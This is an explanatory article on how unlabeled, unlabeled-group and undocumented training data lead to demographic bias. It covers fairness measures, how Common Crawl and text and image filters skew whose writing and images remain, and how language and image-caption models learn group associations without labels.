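# Bias from unlabeled and undocumented training data

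## What is missing when data are unlabeled or undocumented

Machine-learning systems find patterns in training data, which are examples such as loan records, X-ray images or web pages. If the examples show one group of people less often than another, less favorably, or with more incorrect labels, the system can reproduce the difference. Bias here means a systematic difference between demographic groups in how a system depicts people or how well it serves them. Developers can look for bias most easily when they know what each record means, whom it concerns and where it came from, but very often they lack at least one of these facts.

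### Three absences

"Unlabeled" data may lack target labels, group labels or both, and what can go wrong depends a good deal on which are missing. Target labels are the answers a model should learn to predict. A hospital's chest X-rays lack them if no radiologist has noted which images show pneumonia. Group labels record the demographic group a person belongs to or appears to belong to. A bank that knows which past borrowers repaid but never asked about their race has target labels but no group labels. Labeled data can still lack documentation. For example, a programmer might download a folder of face photographs from a forum, each tagged with an age and a sex, but nobody can say who took the pictures, who chose them or what the compiler threw out.

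Group labels are often missing for legal reasons. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, a survey by Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), cites the European Union's data protection law, which restricts the collection of data on ethnic origin or religion, and US credit rules, under which lenders are expected to be fair without collecting an applicant's race or sex. People also withhold such information. The survey reports that only 14% of teenage users share their complete profiles on Meta.

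One dataset can have all three gaps. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its V4 language models in April 2026 after training them on more than 32 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), sorts this corpus into mathematical content, code, web pages, long documents and "other high-quality categories". In the model card, DeepSeek (2026) lists the sources as public internet data and licensed data from third parties. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that the report names no specific datasets or license sources. In its listing for the larger V4 model, NVIDIA marks the collection and labeling of the training data as "Undisclosed".

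DeepSeek's staff add target labels only later, when they write or annotate question-and-answer pairs for a further stage of training. It is safe to infer that the corpus has no group labels, because DeepSeek reports that it does not intentionally collect personal information and tries to screen it out. Most webpages do not even identify their author in machine-readable form, as Kandpal and Raffel point out in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025).

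### How models learn with and without labels

Supervised learning needs a target label on every record. The model takes in a record, such as an X-ray, and predicts its label. The training program measures the difference between the prediction and the actual label, then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the error slightly smaller. After many rounds, the model can predict labels for new records. Whoever or whatever produced the labels entirely determines which predictions count as correct during training.

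Semi-supervised learning uses labels for only a small part of the data. *The Rich Get Richer* (Zhu, Luo and Liu, 2021) analyzes a common method in which the model learns from the labeled records, predicts labels for the rest, and then trains on both, using its predictions (pseudo-labels) in place of the missing labels. In one of the paper's image experiments, only 250 pictures had labels, 25 for each of ten classes. This costs far less than labeling everything, but if the model handles a group badly at the start, it can then train on less accurate pseudo-labels for that group and perform worse on it.

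Self-supervised learning trains a model on a task built from the data itself, which *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) calls a "pretext task". A language model, for example, predicts the next word of a sentence from the words before it, and the sentence already contains the answer. A common method for images makes two altered copies of a photograph, by cropping or flipping it, and trains the model to give the two copies similar internal descriptions and other photographs different ones. Developers usually start with this training on a very large scale, called pretraining, and then adapt the model to particular uses with a much smaller set of labeled examples.

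Developers work this way because of cost and scale. Collecting and labeling data can be expensive and slow (Gui, Chen and colleagues, 2023, *A Survey on Self-supervised Learning*). Scraping text from the web costs next to nothing, but paying people to write the same text would be expensive even without labeling. Kandpal and Raffel estimated that cost by assuming that people write 30 words a minute without stopping to think and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. At that rate, a trillion words cost about $2.1 billion. By this deliberately low estimate, the training text for each of 64 language models would have cost at least ten times as much to write as the model cost to train, and about 300 times as much for GPT-4.

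The datasets are also too large for people to read. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that language datasets grow 3.7-fold a year and that the largest contain tens of trillions of words. Someone reading 250 words a minute, 2,000 hours a year, would need more than 300,000 years to read ten trillion words. Developers therefore leave most of the selection to filters, which are automatic rules or models that determine what stays in the corpus.

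### Two kinds of harm

A biased system can cause allocative harm, where a group gets fewer loans, jobs or correct diagnoses than it should, or representational harm, where the system demeans a group, stereotypes it or leaves it out. Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford and others drew this distinction in 2017. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) illustrates representational harm with search engines. Searches for "doctor" returned more images of men than of women, and searches for "Black girls" returned pornographic sites while searches for "white girls" did not. Such results can affect what people believe about a group, and so its standing in society, even when no one loses a job or a loan. *The Lifecycle of "Facts"* (2022), a survey of bias in databases of facts, includes "lack of representation altogether" among representational harms.

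The line between representational and allocative harms is not sharp, and some harms fit neither category. A speech recognizer that mishears one accent more often than another serves some people worse without insulting them or denying them a loan. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) treats this as a separate category, quality-of-service harm. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) notes that representational harms are often upstream of allocative ones. A model that has learned a stereotype about women and engineering, for instance, may do little damage in a chat window but more in a tool that ranks job applications.

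### Three measures of fairness

Researchers have settled on a few standard measures for decisions about people. The example below uses invented figures for a bank whose model approves or rejects 150 loan applicants from two groups, Blue and Green. It assumes we know whether each applicant would have repaid, including those the bank rejected, which real lenders seldom know.

| | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|
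| Applicants | 100 | 50 |
| Would repay | 60 | 25 |
| Would repay, and approved | 54 | 15 |
| Would default | 40 | 25 |
| Would default, and approved | 8 | 5 |

Write Ŷ = 1 for an approval, Y = 1 for an applicant who would repay, and G for the group.

Demographic parity requires the approval rate, Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G), to be the same in both groups. The bank approves 62 of 100 Blue applicants (62%) and 20 of 50 Green applicants (40%). The gap is 22 percentage points, so the model does not satisfy demographic parity.

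Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed equalized odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). This measure requires Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G, Y = y) to be equal across groups, both for people who would repay and for people who would default. Among those who would repay, the model approves 54 of 60 in the Blue group and 15 of 25 in the Green group, so the true positive rates are 90% and 60%. Among those who would default, it approves 8 of 40 in the Blue group and 5 of 25 in the Green group, a false positive rate of 20% in each. The model fails equalized odds too, because the true positive rates differ by 30 percentage points. A looser version, equal opportunity, requires only the true positive rates to be equal.

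Worst-group accuracy is the lowest share of correct decisions in any group. Correct decisions are approvals of people who would repay and rejections of people who would default. There are 54 + 32 = 86 correct decisions for the 100 Blue applicants and 15 + 20 = 35 for the 50 Green applicants, so worst-group accuracy is Green's 70%. Average accuracy over all 150 applicants is 81%, which mostly reflects the larger group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) explains that worst-group accuracy indicates how a model would perform if its future cases came mainly from the group for which it is least accurate.

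The measures can disagree, and each has a weakness. Hardt and colleagues object that a bank can satisfy demographic parity by approving the wrong people, and that a flawless model can fail it. If this bank approved eleven more Green applicants, all of whom would default, both groups would have a 62% approval rate, but Green accuracy would drop to 48%. If it instead approved exactly the people who would repay, it would accept 60% of Blue and 50% of Green applicants, which violates demographic parity but satisfies equalized odds. A poor model can also satisfy equalized odds easily. Approving everyone makes all the rates 100%, but worst-group accuracy then falls to 50%.

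A bank needs different labels for different measures of bias. Without the group column, it can calculate only average accuracy, which is 81% and looks respectable. Without the repayment rows, it can still check demographic parity by comparing approval rates of 62% and 40%, but it cannot compute equalized odds or worst-group accuracy. If only the documentation is missing, the bank can still calculate all three, but nobody can tell whether these 150 people resemble next year's applicants. None of the three measures captures representational harms such as a demeaning caption or a missing group. Researchers have to measure those differently, for example by checking how often a model's text links a group with insults.

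### How an absence leads to bias

Missing labels or documentation can make it easier to overlook a skew already in the data. Suppose that most photographs of surgeons on the web show men. A developer who trains a model on these photographs without labeling or inspecting them may get one that links surgery with men.

When labels are missing, people can also use a model to supply them. The hospital with the unread X-rays might do this, and if the model misses pneumonia more often in women, it adds errors that the original images did not contain. The next model is then trained to treat those errors as correct answers.

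Missing group labels can also prevent anyone from measuring how a model treats each group. The bank's model approves 90% of the Blue applicants who would repay and 60% of the Green ones, whether or not the bank records applicants' groups. Deleting the group column doesn't stop a model from treating the groups differently, because other features can reveal membership. Hardt and colleagues call such features "redundant encodings" and reject the idea that ignoring a protected attribute makes a system fair. For example, in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell patients' sex from chest X-rays in NIH, a public collection. It scored 0.998 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

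These routes require different evidence. Showing that a skew passed from the data to the model requires finding it in both. Showing that machine-made labels caused the damage requires comparing them with better labels. A missing group label is not evidence for or against unfairness.

### No neutral dataset to compare with

Even carefully labeled data can be biased, and unlabeled data still reflect human choices. Lao (2026), in *Unlabeled ≠ No Human Supervision in Visual Learning*, argues that people shape unlabeled images at every step, from the photographer who centers the subject to the researcher who picks the source. For example, an ordinary image search for "cup" returns many cups with the handle on the right. Training methods also reflect human judgments, such as whether to flip photographs left to right, which is harmless for most objects but can reverse the meaning of a road sign.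 Lao's examples concern objects, and demographic skew needs its own evidence, but the same argument applies because people still shape the data when no one labels them.

Human labels introduce other distortions. Ceccon and colleagues mention arrest records, which reflect where the police patrol, and medical records, which miss illness in people who get poor care. To see how much such errors matter, they altered the training portions of seven datasets. In some runs they removed members of the disadvantaged group. In others they changed that group's positive labels to negative, so that in the NIH X-rays, for example, women with a disease were labeled healthy. They tested each model on unaltered data and measured the gap in true positive rates between the groups.

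With the original NIH labels, the gap between men and women was 0.01. Removing every woman from the training data raised it to 0.06. Flipping a fifth of the women's positive labels raised it to 0.09, and flipping all of them raised it to 0.48. In that dataset, training on no women widened the gap less than training on women with a modest share of wrong labels. Results differed in other datasets. In Compas, a dataset on reoffending, flipping every such label only changed the gap from 0.17 to 0.15, while in a dataset on income, removing all women widened it from 0.08 to 0.21.

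The experiment is good evidence that bad labels can do more damage than people missing from the data. It doesn't measure how inaccurate real labels are, because the researchers chose the error rates. Their unaltered test data were also a random sample of the original records, so they still contain any mistakes the original labelers made.

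## How crawling and filtering change who appears in the data

Before a language model can learn from a web page, a crawler (a program that downloads pages) has to find the page, and automatic filters have to accept it. The filters check what language the page is in, whether it contains forbidden words and whether it resembles writing that the developers consider good. Each of these steps can exclude some people's writing more often than other people's, even though none of them checks who wrote the page.

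### What the crawler reaches

Many developers start from Common Crawl, a small US nonprofit that has published free archives of web pages since 2008. Each monthly archive covers roughly 2 to 3 billion addresses, according to *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (2026). The organization's main crawl engineer told Baack (2024), in an interview for *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, that this is a "very, very small" share of the web, and called descriptions of it as the entire web "absolutely not true".

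Common Crawl keeps a database of known addresses, about 25 billion in August 2023, and chooses among them mainly by harmonic centrality, a measure of how closely other sites link to a site. The score of a site x is the sum of 1/d(y, x) over every other site y, where d(y, x) is the number of links a visitor must follow to get from y to x. A site that links directly to x adds 1, a site two links away adds 1/2, and a site with no path to x adds nothing. Common Crawl is more likely to include a domain with a high score, and it includes more of that domain's pages. Pages it has not fetched for a while get extra points, but about half of each crawl still repeats addresses from earlier ones.

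Wikipedia is therefore included every time, while the site of a village association with two inbound links may never be. Baack infers that the rule disadvantages "digitally marginalized communities", which is plausible, though Baack did not count their sites. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026) offers some indirect evidence. In a simulation with room for only 10% of the available pages, choosing sites by centrality reached 223 top-level domains (endings such as .uk or .jp), compared with 422 when sites were chosen at random. A top-level domain is only a rough guide to where a site's authors live.

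Site owners can also keep crawlers out with a robots.txt file, which lists the parts of a site that each crawler may visit. Common Crawl says its crawler obeys these files. Baack reports that the New York Times and Facebook use them to block crawlers from most or all of their pages. OpenAI announced in August 2023 that its crawler would obey them too, and several organizations then called on site owners to block AI companies (*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets*, 2025).

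The crawler also runs from the United States, so a site that offers several languages may send it the English version. Many pages contain little text to learn from. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) counted 194.9 billion page captures across the archive, and only 58% yielded at least 500 characters of clean text. A photographer's portfolio, for example, can easily fall below that threshold.

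*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) estimated where the pages in C4, an English corpus that Google researchers built from the April 2019 crawl, were hosted. In a sample of 175,000 pages, 51.3% were hosted in the United States. India hosted 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03% as many, although both countries have tens of millions of English speakers. These figures probably exaggerate the gap, because many sites rent servers abroad. C4's filters may also have contributed to the gap along with the crawler, since the sampled pages had already been filtered.

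### Language detection

Most of the popular corpora made from Common Crawl contain only English. Developers run a small program that estimates the probability that each page is in English, then discard pages below a cutoff. The cutoff was 0.50 for Meta's LLaMA model, 0.65 for the RefinedWeb corpus, and 0.99 for C4. The developers did not all use the same program, so these cutoffs are not directly comparable.

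In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) tested how such filters affect different people's pages. They collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page and extracted the owner's interests, occupation and country from that page when available. They then took another page at random from each site and ran ten filters on it, four of them language detectors. For most filters, they looked at which pages a developer would remove by cutting the lowest-scoring 10%.

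CLD2, one of the detectors, removed pages from Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages from Northern Europe. Subject matter explains part of this gap, since 29% of the Eastern Asian sites belonged to a group of mostly commercial equipment pages that scored badly everywhere. But when Lucy and colleagues controlled for topic and length, pages from Asia still had the lowest scores of any continent on all four detectors. Some of these pages were in English but full of local names, which the detectors classified as another language. Others were bilingual, such as a company page with the same paragraph in English and Chinese.

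Before they began, Lucy and colleagues had to discard pages that a detector scored at 0.5 or below, so they may have missed some of the worst-affected English pages. They found no significant relationship between a country's scores and its gross domestic product, which suggests that the filters don't simply favor rich countries.

### Rules and word lists

Developers also apply simple rules to remove menus, placeholder text and other unwanted text. C4's rules drop any line that has fewer than three words or does not end in punctuation, and any page with fewer than five sentences. Google DeepMind's rules for its Gopher model test length, repetition, symbols and the presence of common words such as "the" and "with". Lucy and colleagues found that the Gopher rules removed 42% of jewelry designers' pages and 16% of counselors' pages. Removal rates differed less between regions, at 31% for Eastern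 Asia and 26% for Northern Europe.

C4's builders deleted every page that contained any word on a public list of "bad" words. The list was originally used to keep a search engine from suggesting obscene phrases. It includes slurs and the words "sex" and "porn", so a page of advice on safe sex was deleted too.

Dodge and colleagues rebuilt C4 without the word-list filter and compared the two versions. The filter had removed 30 million of 395 million pages, about 8%, but these pages were long and held about 21% of the text. They sorted a random 100,000 of the deleted pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics.

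The researchers also searched for words that name a group, and found that the list was more likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. When they read a sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", they judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be neither offensive nor sexual. Most of the sample was therefore material the list was meant to remove, but the list also removed articles on subjects such as same-sex marriage.

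Dodge and colleagues compared dialects using a statistical model that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets and US census data. The model estimates whether a text is closest to African American English, Hispanic-aligned English, White-aligned English or a fourth category.

| Closest dialect | Pages the word list removed | Share of the finished corpus |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.07% |
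| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

The removal rates are very unequal, but the word list only partly explains why African American English is scarce. The table implies that the dialect made up about 0.11% of pages before the word list was applied and 0.07% after. The low starting share could mean that the crawler found little of it, that earlier filters removed it, or that a model trained on tweets fails to recognize it in web pages. The dialect estimate is also weak evidence about any individual author, since many Black Americans write web pages in standard English.

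Developers can block web addresses instead of words. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes OSCAR 22.01, a corpus whose makers used a list of about 3.7 million adult addresses. People and automated searches update the list several times a week. Such a list would not block a hospital page about breast cancer unless the hospital is on it. But the list includes some social networks that carry adult posts, and blocking a whole network also removes what everyone else writes there.

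### Quality classifiers

A page that passes these rules may still be badly written or useless, so many developers train a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories, to tell "high-quality" text from the rest. For GPT-3, released in 2020, OpenAI trained one to distinguish a random sample of Common Crawl from Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The classifier counts words and short phrases, multiplies each count by a learned weight, and converts the total z into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). OpenAI then sampled pages by score, so low-scoring pages were less likely to enter the corpus.

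This procedure defines quality as resemblance to the reference texts, and the people who write those texts are not a cross-section of the public. In 2016, 71% of Reddit users were male. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) asked whether the resulting classifier also scores some communities' writing lower. OpenAI had not released the classifier, so the researchers built a replica from the published description. The replica distinguished reference text from ordinary web text with 92% accuracy.

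They applied the replica to 910,000 articles from the online newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. School newspapers are useful here because they cover similar subjects and each has a known location. For 968 of the schools, the researchers used regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. Average scores rose by one percentage point with each of the following:

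- a 14-point increase in the urban share of the county's population
- a 17-point increase in the share of local adults with a college degree
- a doubling of local home values
- a quadrupling of the number of students

These effects are small, but they add up. For example, one public school might be in an entirely urban county, in a neighborhood where 60% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $600,000. Another of the same size might be in a county that is 60% rural, in a neighborhood where those figures are 20% and $150,000. The regression predicts a gap of about 8.5 percentage points between their newspapers' average scores. Even so, all the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

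Subject matter made more difference. Opinion articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those about sports scored 25 points higher than those about food. Doubling an article's length added 9 points. A short first-person article about the school cafeteria would score low whatever county it came from.

Gururangan and colleagues used other standards to test whether the classifier detects better writing, which could explain the differences between schools if some teach writing better. The replica gave similar scores to news sites that fact-checkers rated reliable and unreliable. On 12,100 essays from an English proficiency exam, its scores correlated only weakly (0.12) with the examiners' grades and depended far more on the essay question. It also scored Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays below amateur fan fiction. These results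 make it hard to interpret a low score as a sign of bad writing.

Lucy and colleagues found the same dependence on subject when they varied the reference texts. A filter that used Reddit-linked pages as its model of quality placed 43% of game developers' pages in the top 10% of all pages and 31% of home inspectors' pages in the bottom 10%. A filter that used Wikipedia gave high scores to pages by sopranos, conductors and composers. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on all the model-based quality filters. Individuals' pages generally scored higher than organizations' pages, although the researchers had expected the opposite because organizations might be able to afford professional editors.

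Developers have since adopted newer classifiers. Ostendorff compared ten from four projects that turn Common Crawl into training data: DCLM, FineWeb-Edu, Nemotron-CC and GneissWeb. The original DCLM classifier learned to recognize good text from a set of instructions and answers and from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. FineWeb-Edu rates pages by educational value. Nemotron-CC combines three classifiers to sort pages into five levels, and GneissWeb uses several that specialize in subjects such as science and medicine.

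Ostendorff ran the ten classifiers on 3 million pages from early 2024. The DCLM classifier gave non-English sites a median score of 0.29 and English sites 0.0005, while Nemotron-CC's quality classifier scored English sites higher, at 0.49 compared with 0.37 for non-English sites. One filter's bias therefore doesn't reliably predict another's, though these language differences may matter little in an English-only corpus, where a language filter has already removed most of the affected pages. Site scores from DCLM barely correlated with GneissWeb's measure of quality (−0.06), while those from Nemotron-CC correlated moderately (about 0.53). Ostendorff compared languages but did not examine dialect, sex or race, so the 2021 and 2022 findings about dialect and wealth may or may not hold for these classifiers.

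Ostendorff also proposes using such scores during the crawl. The crawler would fetch three pages from each site and fetch more only if those scored well. In simulations, this gathered up to 7.8 times as many high-scoring pages per download as visiting all sites equally. Ostendorff warns that this method could reduce the representation of languages and regions that the classifiers score poorly. Developers could not recover the skipped pages by applying a different filter to the archive, as they can when filtering happens after the crawl, because the crawler would never have fetched them.

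### Matching images to captions

Training an image model requires images with descriptions, which developers usually take from the web. The description is often the alt text, which a site provides for people who cannot see the image. On the home pages of a million popular websites, 22% of images had no alt text, and 11% of the images with alt text had uninformative text such as "blank". Developers therefore want to test whether a description fits its image.

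The usual test relies on CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million images with English captions. CLIP converts an image into a list of numbers u and a caption into a list v of the same length. The filter computes their cosine similarity, u·v/(|u||v|), which is higher when the two lists point in similar directions, and keeps the pair if the result exceeds a threshold. LAION-400M, a dataset of 400 million pairs, used a threshold of 0.3. DataComp, an academic competition to build better image datasets, set the threshold to keep the top 30% of its pool, which meant 0.243 for one version of CLIP and 0.281 for another.

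Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, repeated the DataComp procedure on a pool of 12.8 million pairs. The pool had no group labels, so they used software to estimate them. Amazon's face analysis tool found exactly one face in about 11,000 of 100,000 sampled images and classified each as male or female. Male faces outnumbered female faces by 42% before filtering and by 64% afterward, so the female share fell from about 41% to 38%. A second method, which compared the images with photographs of people who had reported their own sex, showed a smaller drop, from about 44% to 42%.

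The averages don't show that the filter kept girls more often than boys among people under 20, but men more often than women among older people. The filter also removed captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian" and "transgender" at higher rates than captions that named other groups, although CLIP's developers had not designed it to detect offensive content.

The filter most often removed images of people whom the software classified as Asian, followed by White, Latino and Black. By this estimate, Black people therefore made up a larger share of the images that remained than of the original pool. Hong and colleagues call these groups "imputed" because software that guesses race from a face makes many mistakes.

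Language made the largest difference. English captions were 35.5% of the sample, and the filter kept 48% of them, compared with 30% of all pairs, so their share would rise to about 57%. This is unsurprising because CLIP learned from English captions and does not score Thai captions reliably. Captions in other Western languages, such as Spanish and Dutch, were kept at the next highest rates.

Hong and colleagues do not claim that CLIP rejects an image because of the person in it. Some groups may appear more often on sites with careful alt text, such as stock-photo libraries, whose images passed at a very high rate. Whatever the reason, the filtering changes how often some groups appear in the finished dataset.

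### Exclusion amplification

Hong and colleagues use the term "exclusion amplification" for cases where a filter removes an already scarce group at a higher rate than everyone else. Suppose a group appears in 100 of the 1,000 images in a pool, or 10%. If a filter keeps 20% of the group's images and 30% of the others, 20 images of the group and 270 others remain, so the group's share falls to 20/290, or about 6.9%.

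In general, if a group's share is s and the filter keeps a fraction k of its items and a fraction m of the rest, the new share is sk/(sk + (1 − s)m). For a given s, the new share depends only on the ratio of k to m. A filter that kept 2% of the group's images and 3% of the rest would also produce 6.9%, but it would leave only 2 images of the group instead of 20. A developer who reports only the final share would miss that loss.

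Developers usually apply several filters in a row, so small differences can compound. If a second filter in the example also kept 20% of the group's images and 30% of the rest, the group would fall to 4 images out of 85, or 4.7%. Real filters might overlap, so that the second mostly catches pages the first would have removed, or they might have opposite biases. Lucy and colleagues tested each filter separately and point out that the order and combination of filters could change the results.

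### Why developers filter anyway

Developers have good reasons to filter. Common Crawl deliberately leaves hate speech in its archives, because some researchers want to study it, and tells users to clean the data themselves. Its director told Baack that the crawler can get stuck in networks of junk pages until one spam domain dominates what it collects. Without filtering, much of a model's training data would be advertisements, repeated privacy notices and pornography.

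Filtering can also make models more capable. Ostendorff reports a 2025 simulation by Yu and colleagues, who compared ways of choosing pages from a collection of 900 million. Language models trained on randomly chosen pages reached 78% of the performance of models trained on the best available selection. Models reached 95% when a quality classifier guided the choice, and 70% when pages were chosen by their number of incoming links. For images, DataComp got its best results with a method that included CLIP filtering.

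However, aggressive filtering can make models worse at some tasks, as it did in a 2021 experiment with a GPT-3-style filter, cited by both Gururangan and colleagues and Lucy and colleagues. Benchmarks also measure only certain abilities, so a classifier can raise average scores on science questions while discarding most text in a dialect that no question uses.

These filters also don't reliably remove abuse. Hong and colleagues checked about 400,000 DataComp pairs that had passed a filter for sexual content and found 211 with sexually explicit captions. CLIP filtering removed all but 11 of them, but the researchers estimate that between 250,000 and 450,000 such captions would remain after filtering the full pool of 12.8 billion pairs. The C4 word list deleted medical and legal pages but missed insults that contain no listed word.

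Being left out does not always harm a writer. Lucy and colleagues note that some writers would rather not have their work in a training corpus. Dodge and colleagues argue that exclusion harms users, because models will work poorly on text from and about the missing groups. They did not test this by training models, and neither did the other three teams.

### Does under-representation make models unfair?

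Ceccon and colleagues, whose experiments with altered training data appear in the previous section, found much less support than they expected for the idea that a model treats people worse if it has seen fewer of them. In eight comparisons covering sex, race, age, marital status and skin tone, they removed the disadvantaged group from the training data completely. The gap in true positive rates widened significantly in only two comparisons, and in one it shrank significantly, from 0.36 to 0.29.

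Flipping a fifth of the group's positive labels significantly widened the gap in four comparisons, and flipping all of them did so in six. Adding more members of a group to the data can do harm if their labels are wrong, because the model then learns from more mislabeled examples.

Bad labels did the most damage where other features revealed group membership. Suppose a bank's records wrongly show many Green borrowers as defaulting. If a postcode identifies Green applicants, a model can learn to reject people from that postcode. Without such a feature, the false defaults make the model more cautious about everyone, and the gap between groups stays small. In the two datasets where group membership was hardest to predict, even changing every positive label made no significant difference. Removing the most revealing features one at a time also weakened the effect of bad labels.

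These results come from supervised classifiers that answer narrow questions. Five of the datasets were tables on subjects such as income, employment and credit, and their main results came from logistic regression, a simple statistical model. The other two contained chest X-rays and photographs of skin conditions, and the researchers trained neural networks on them. They did not pretrain a language model or an image-caption model on unlabeled web data.

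The result may not carry over. Pneumonia looks much the same in men and women, so a model trained only on men can still find it in women, but a language model trained without any Yoruba cannot learn it from English. Dialects probably fall in between, since African American English shares most of its vocabulary and grammar with other kinds of English. Also, Ceccon and colleagues measured errors in decisions, which would not show whether a model can describe a group's history or whether it produces stereotyped pictures.

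The finding about labels may apply more directly to the filters. A quality classifier is a supervised model whose developer labels Wikipedia as good and ordinary web pages as bad. If those labels are wrong more often for one group's writing, and vocabulary indicates the group, the conditions resemble those in which Ceccon and colleagues saw the largest gaps.

Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their results as an excuse to neglect inclusion. When there is little accurate, group-labeled data about a disadvantaged group, they recommend saving it for testing models instead of adding it to the training set. For pretraining, the most direct test of a filter's effect would be to train otherwise identical models on equal amounts of text from the same crawl, with and without the filter, and compare how well each model works for the groups whose pages the filter removed.

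## How models learn group associations from unlabeled data

A model trains on whatever data remains after filtering. Even without group labels, it can learn to associate women, Muslims or old people with particular jobs, places or crimes, because training adjusts it to predict which words and images appear together.

### Predicting the next word

A language model gives a probability to every word that could come next. For a text of words w₁ to w_T, training lowers the loss

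L = −Σ log P(w_t | w₁, …, w_{t−1}),

which is large when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually followed.

Suppose a corpus has 100 sentences that begin "The nurse said that", and 80 continue with "she" and 20 with "he". If a model gives "she" probability p and "he" probability 1 − p, its total loss on that word is −80 ln p − 20 ln(1 − p). The loss is 69.3 when p is 0.5, 50.0 when p is 0.8 and 92.9 when p is 0.99. It is lowest at p = 0.8, the share of "she" in the data, so training to minimize the loss teaches the model the association without anyone labeling nurses as mostly women.

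A real corpus rarely repeats the same opening 100 times. But the model uses the same learned numbers to process every sentence, so the pattern can carry over to sentences that weren't in its training data, such as one about a midwife.

In this example, training pushes the model to copy the skew, and penalizes overshooting it more than ignoring it. The skew can still grow when a program uses the model's probabilities to write text. A program that draws words at random according to their probabilities will call about 80 of 100 nurses "she", while one that always picks the most likely word will call all 100 "she".

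### Telling the right caption from the wrong ones

CLIP, the image-caption model that developers also use as a filter, learns from a different task. Training takes a batch of N images with their captions and computes a similarity score s(i, j) between every image i and every caption j. For each image, the loss is

−log [ exp s(i, i) / Σ_j exp s(i, j) ],

and a matching term does the same for each caption. The loss falls when an image scores higher with its own caption than with the other N − 1.

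A model trained to match images with captions can use any visual detail that helps it pick the right caption. If most photographs captioned "nurse" show women and most captioned "plumber" show men, a woman's face is evidence for "nurse" over "plumber". The model can learn to use that evidence even though the captions never mention sex.

The loss is lowest when the score for image x and caption y equals log [P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y))] plus a constant. The ratio inside the logarithm compares how often the image and caption occur together with how often they would by chance. Real models only approximate this optimal score, partly because CLIP's similarity scores have an upper limit.

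### Pointwise mutual information

Researchers use the same quantity, pointwise mutual information or PMI, to measure associations in a corpus directly. For two words u and v,

PMI(u, v) = log₂ [P(u, v) / (P(u)P(v))].

It is zero if the words are independent, 1 if they occur together twice as often as chance would predict, and −1 if they do so half as often. Take an invented corpus of 1,000 pages, where 400 contain "she" and 500 contain "he":

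| Word | Pages | With "she" | With "he" | PMI with "she" | PMI with "he" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 100 | 80 | 25 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| teacher | 100 | 45 | 45 | 0.17 | −0.15 |
| plumber | 50 | 5 | 40 | −2.00 | 0.68 |

The PMI of "nurse" and "she" is log₂(0.08/(0.1 × 0.4)) = log₂ 2 = 1. "Teacher" appears equally often with both pronouns, but its PMI is slightly higher with "she" because "she" is rarer in the corpus as a whole.

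PMI thus separates stereotypes from the general scarcity of a group in the corpus, while a next-word model learns the two together. The log-probability of "she" on a page about nurses is the log-probability of "she" on any page plus the PMI. If a corpus rarely mentions women, "she" becomes less likely after every occupation, including those the corpus associates with women. PMI is unreliable for rare words, since a single chance co-occurrence of two rare words can produce a high value.

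### Early evidence from unlabeled images

In *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, Steed and Caliskan (2020) tested whether models can learn such associations from pictures alone. They examined two existing models trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million web images, without its labels. iGPT predicts the next pixel of an image from the pixels before it, and SimCLRv2 learns to match altered copies of the same image.

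Their test adapts a psychological one that measures how quickly people pair concepts. A model converts each picture w into a list of numbers, and the test computes

s(w, A, B) = mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b),

the picture's average similarity to one set of pictures, A, minus its similarity to another, B. With offices and other career images as A and family images as B, a positive s means that the picture lies closer to careers. The effect size d is the average s for pictures of men minus the average for pictures of women, divided by the standard deviation across all of them.

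Both models associated men with careers and women with family, with an effect size (d) of 0.62 in iGPT and 0.74 in SimCLRv2. Both also associated White people more strongly with tools and Black people more strongly with weapons. iGPT associated men with science and women with the liberal arts, with an effect size of 0.44, but SimCLRv2 showed no such effect.

Steed and Caliskan ran 15 such tests on each model and counted a result as significant if chance would produce it less than 10% of the time. Of the 30 results, 13 were significant, compared with about three expected by chance. Several of the tests that found no significant effect used very few pictures. One of these tested whether the models linked White people with pleasant images and Black people with unpleasant ones, and it found no significant link with six pictures of each group. With 40 pictures of each, iGPT showed a strong effect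 of 1.16.

They also cropped ten computer-generated portraits below the neck and had iGPT fill in the rest, eight times each. In 52.5% of the completed images of women, iGPT put them in a bikini or low-cut top, and in 42.5% of those of men, it put them in a suit or other work clothes. Ten faces are too few for a reliable rate, but the pictures illustrate how an association could affect what a model produces.

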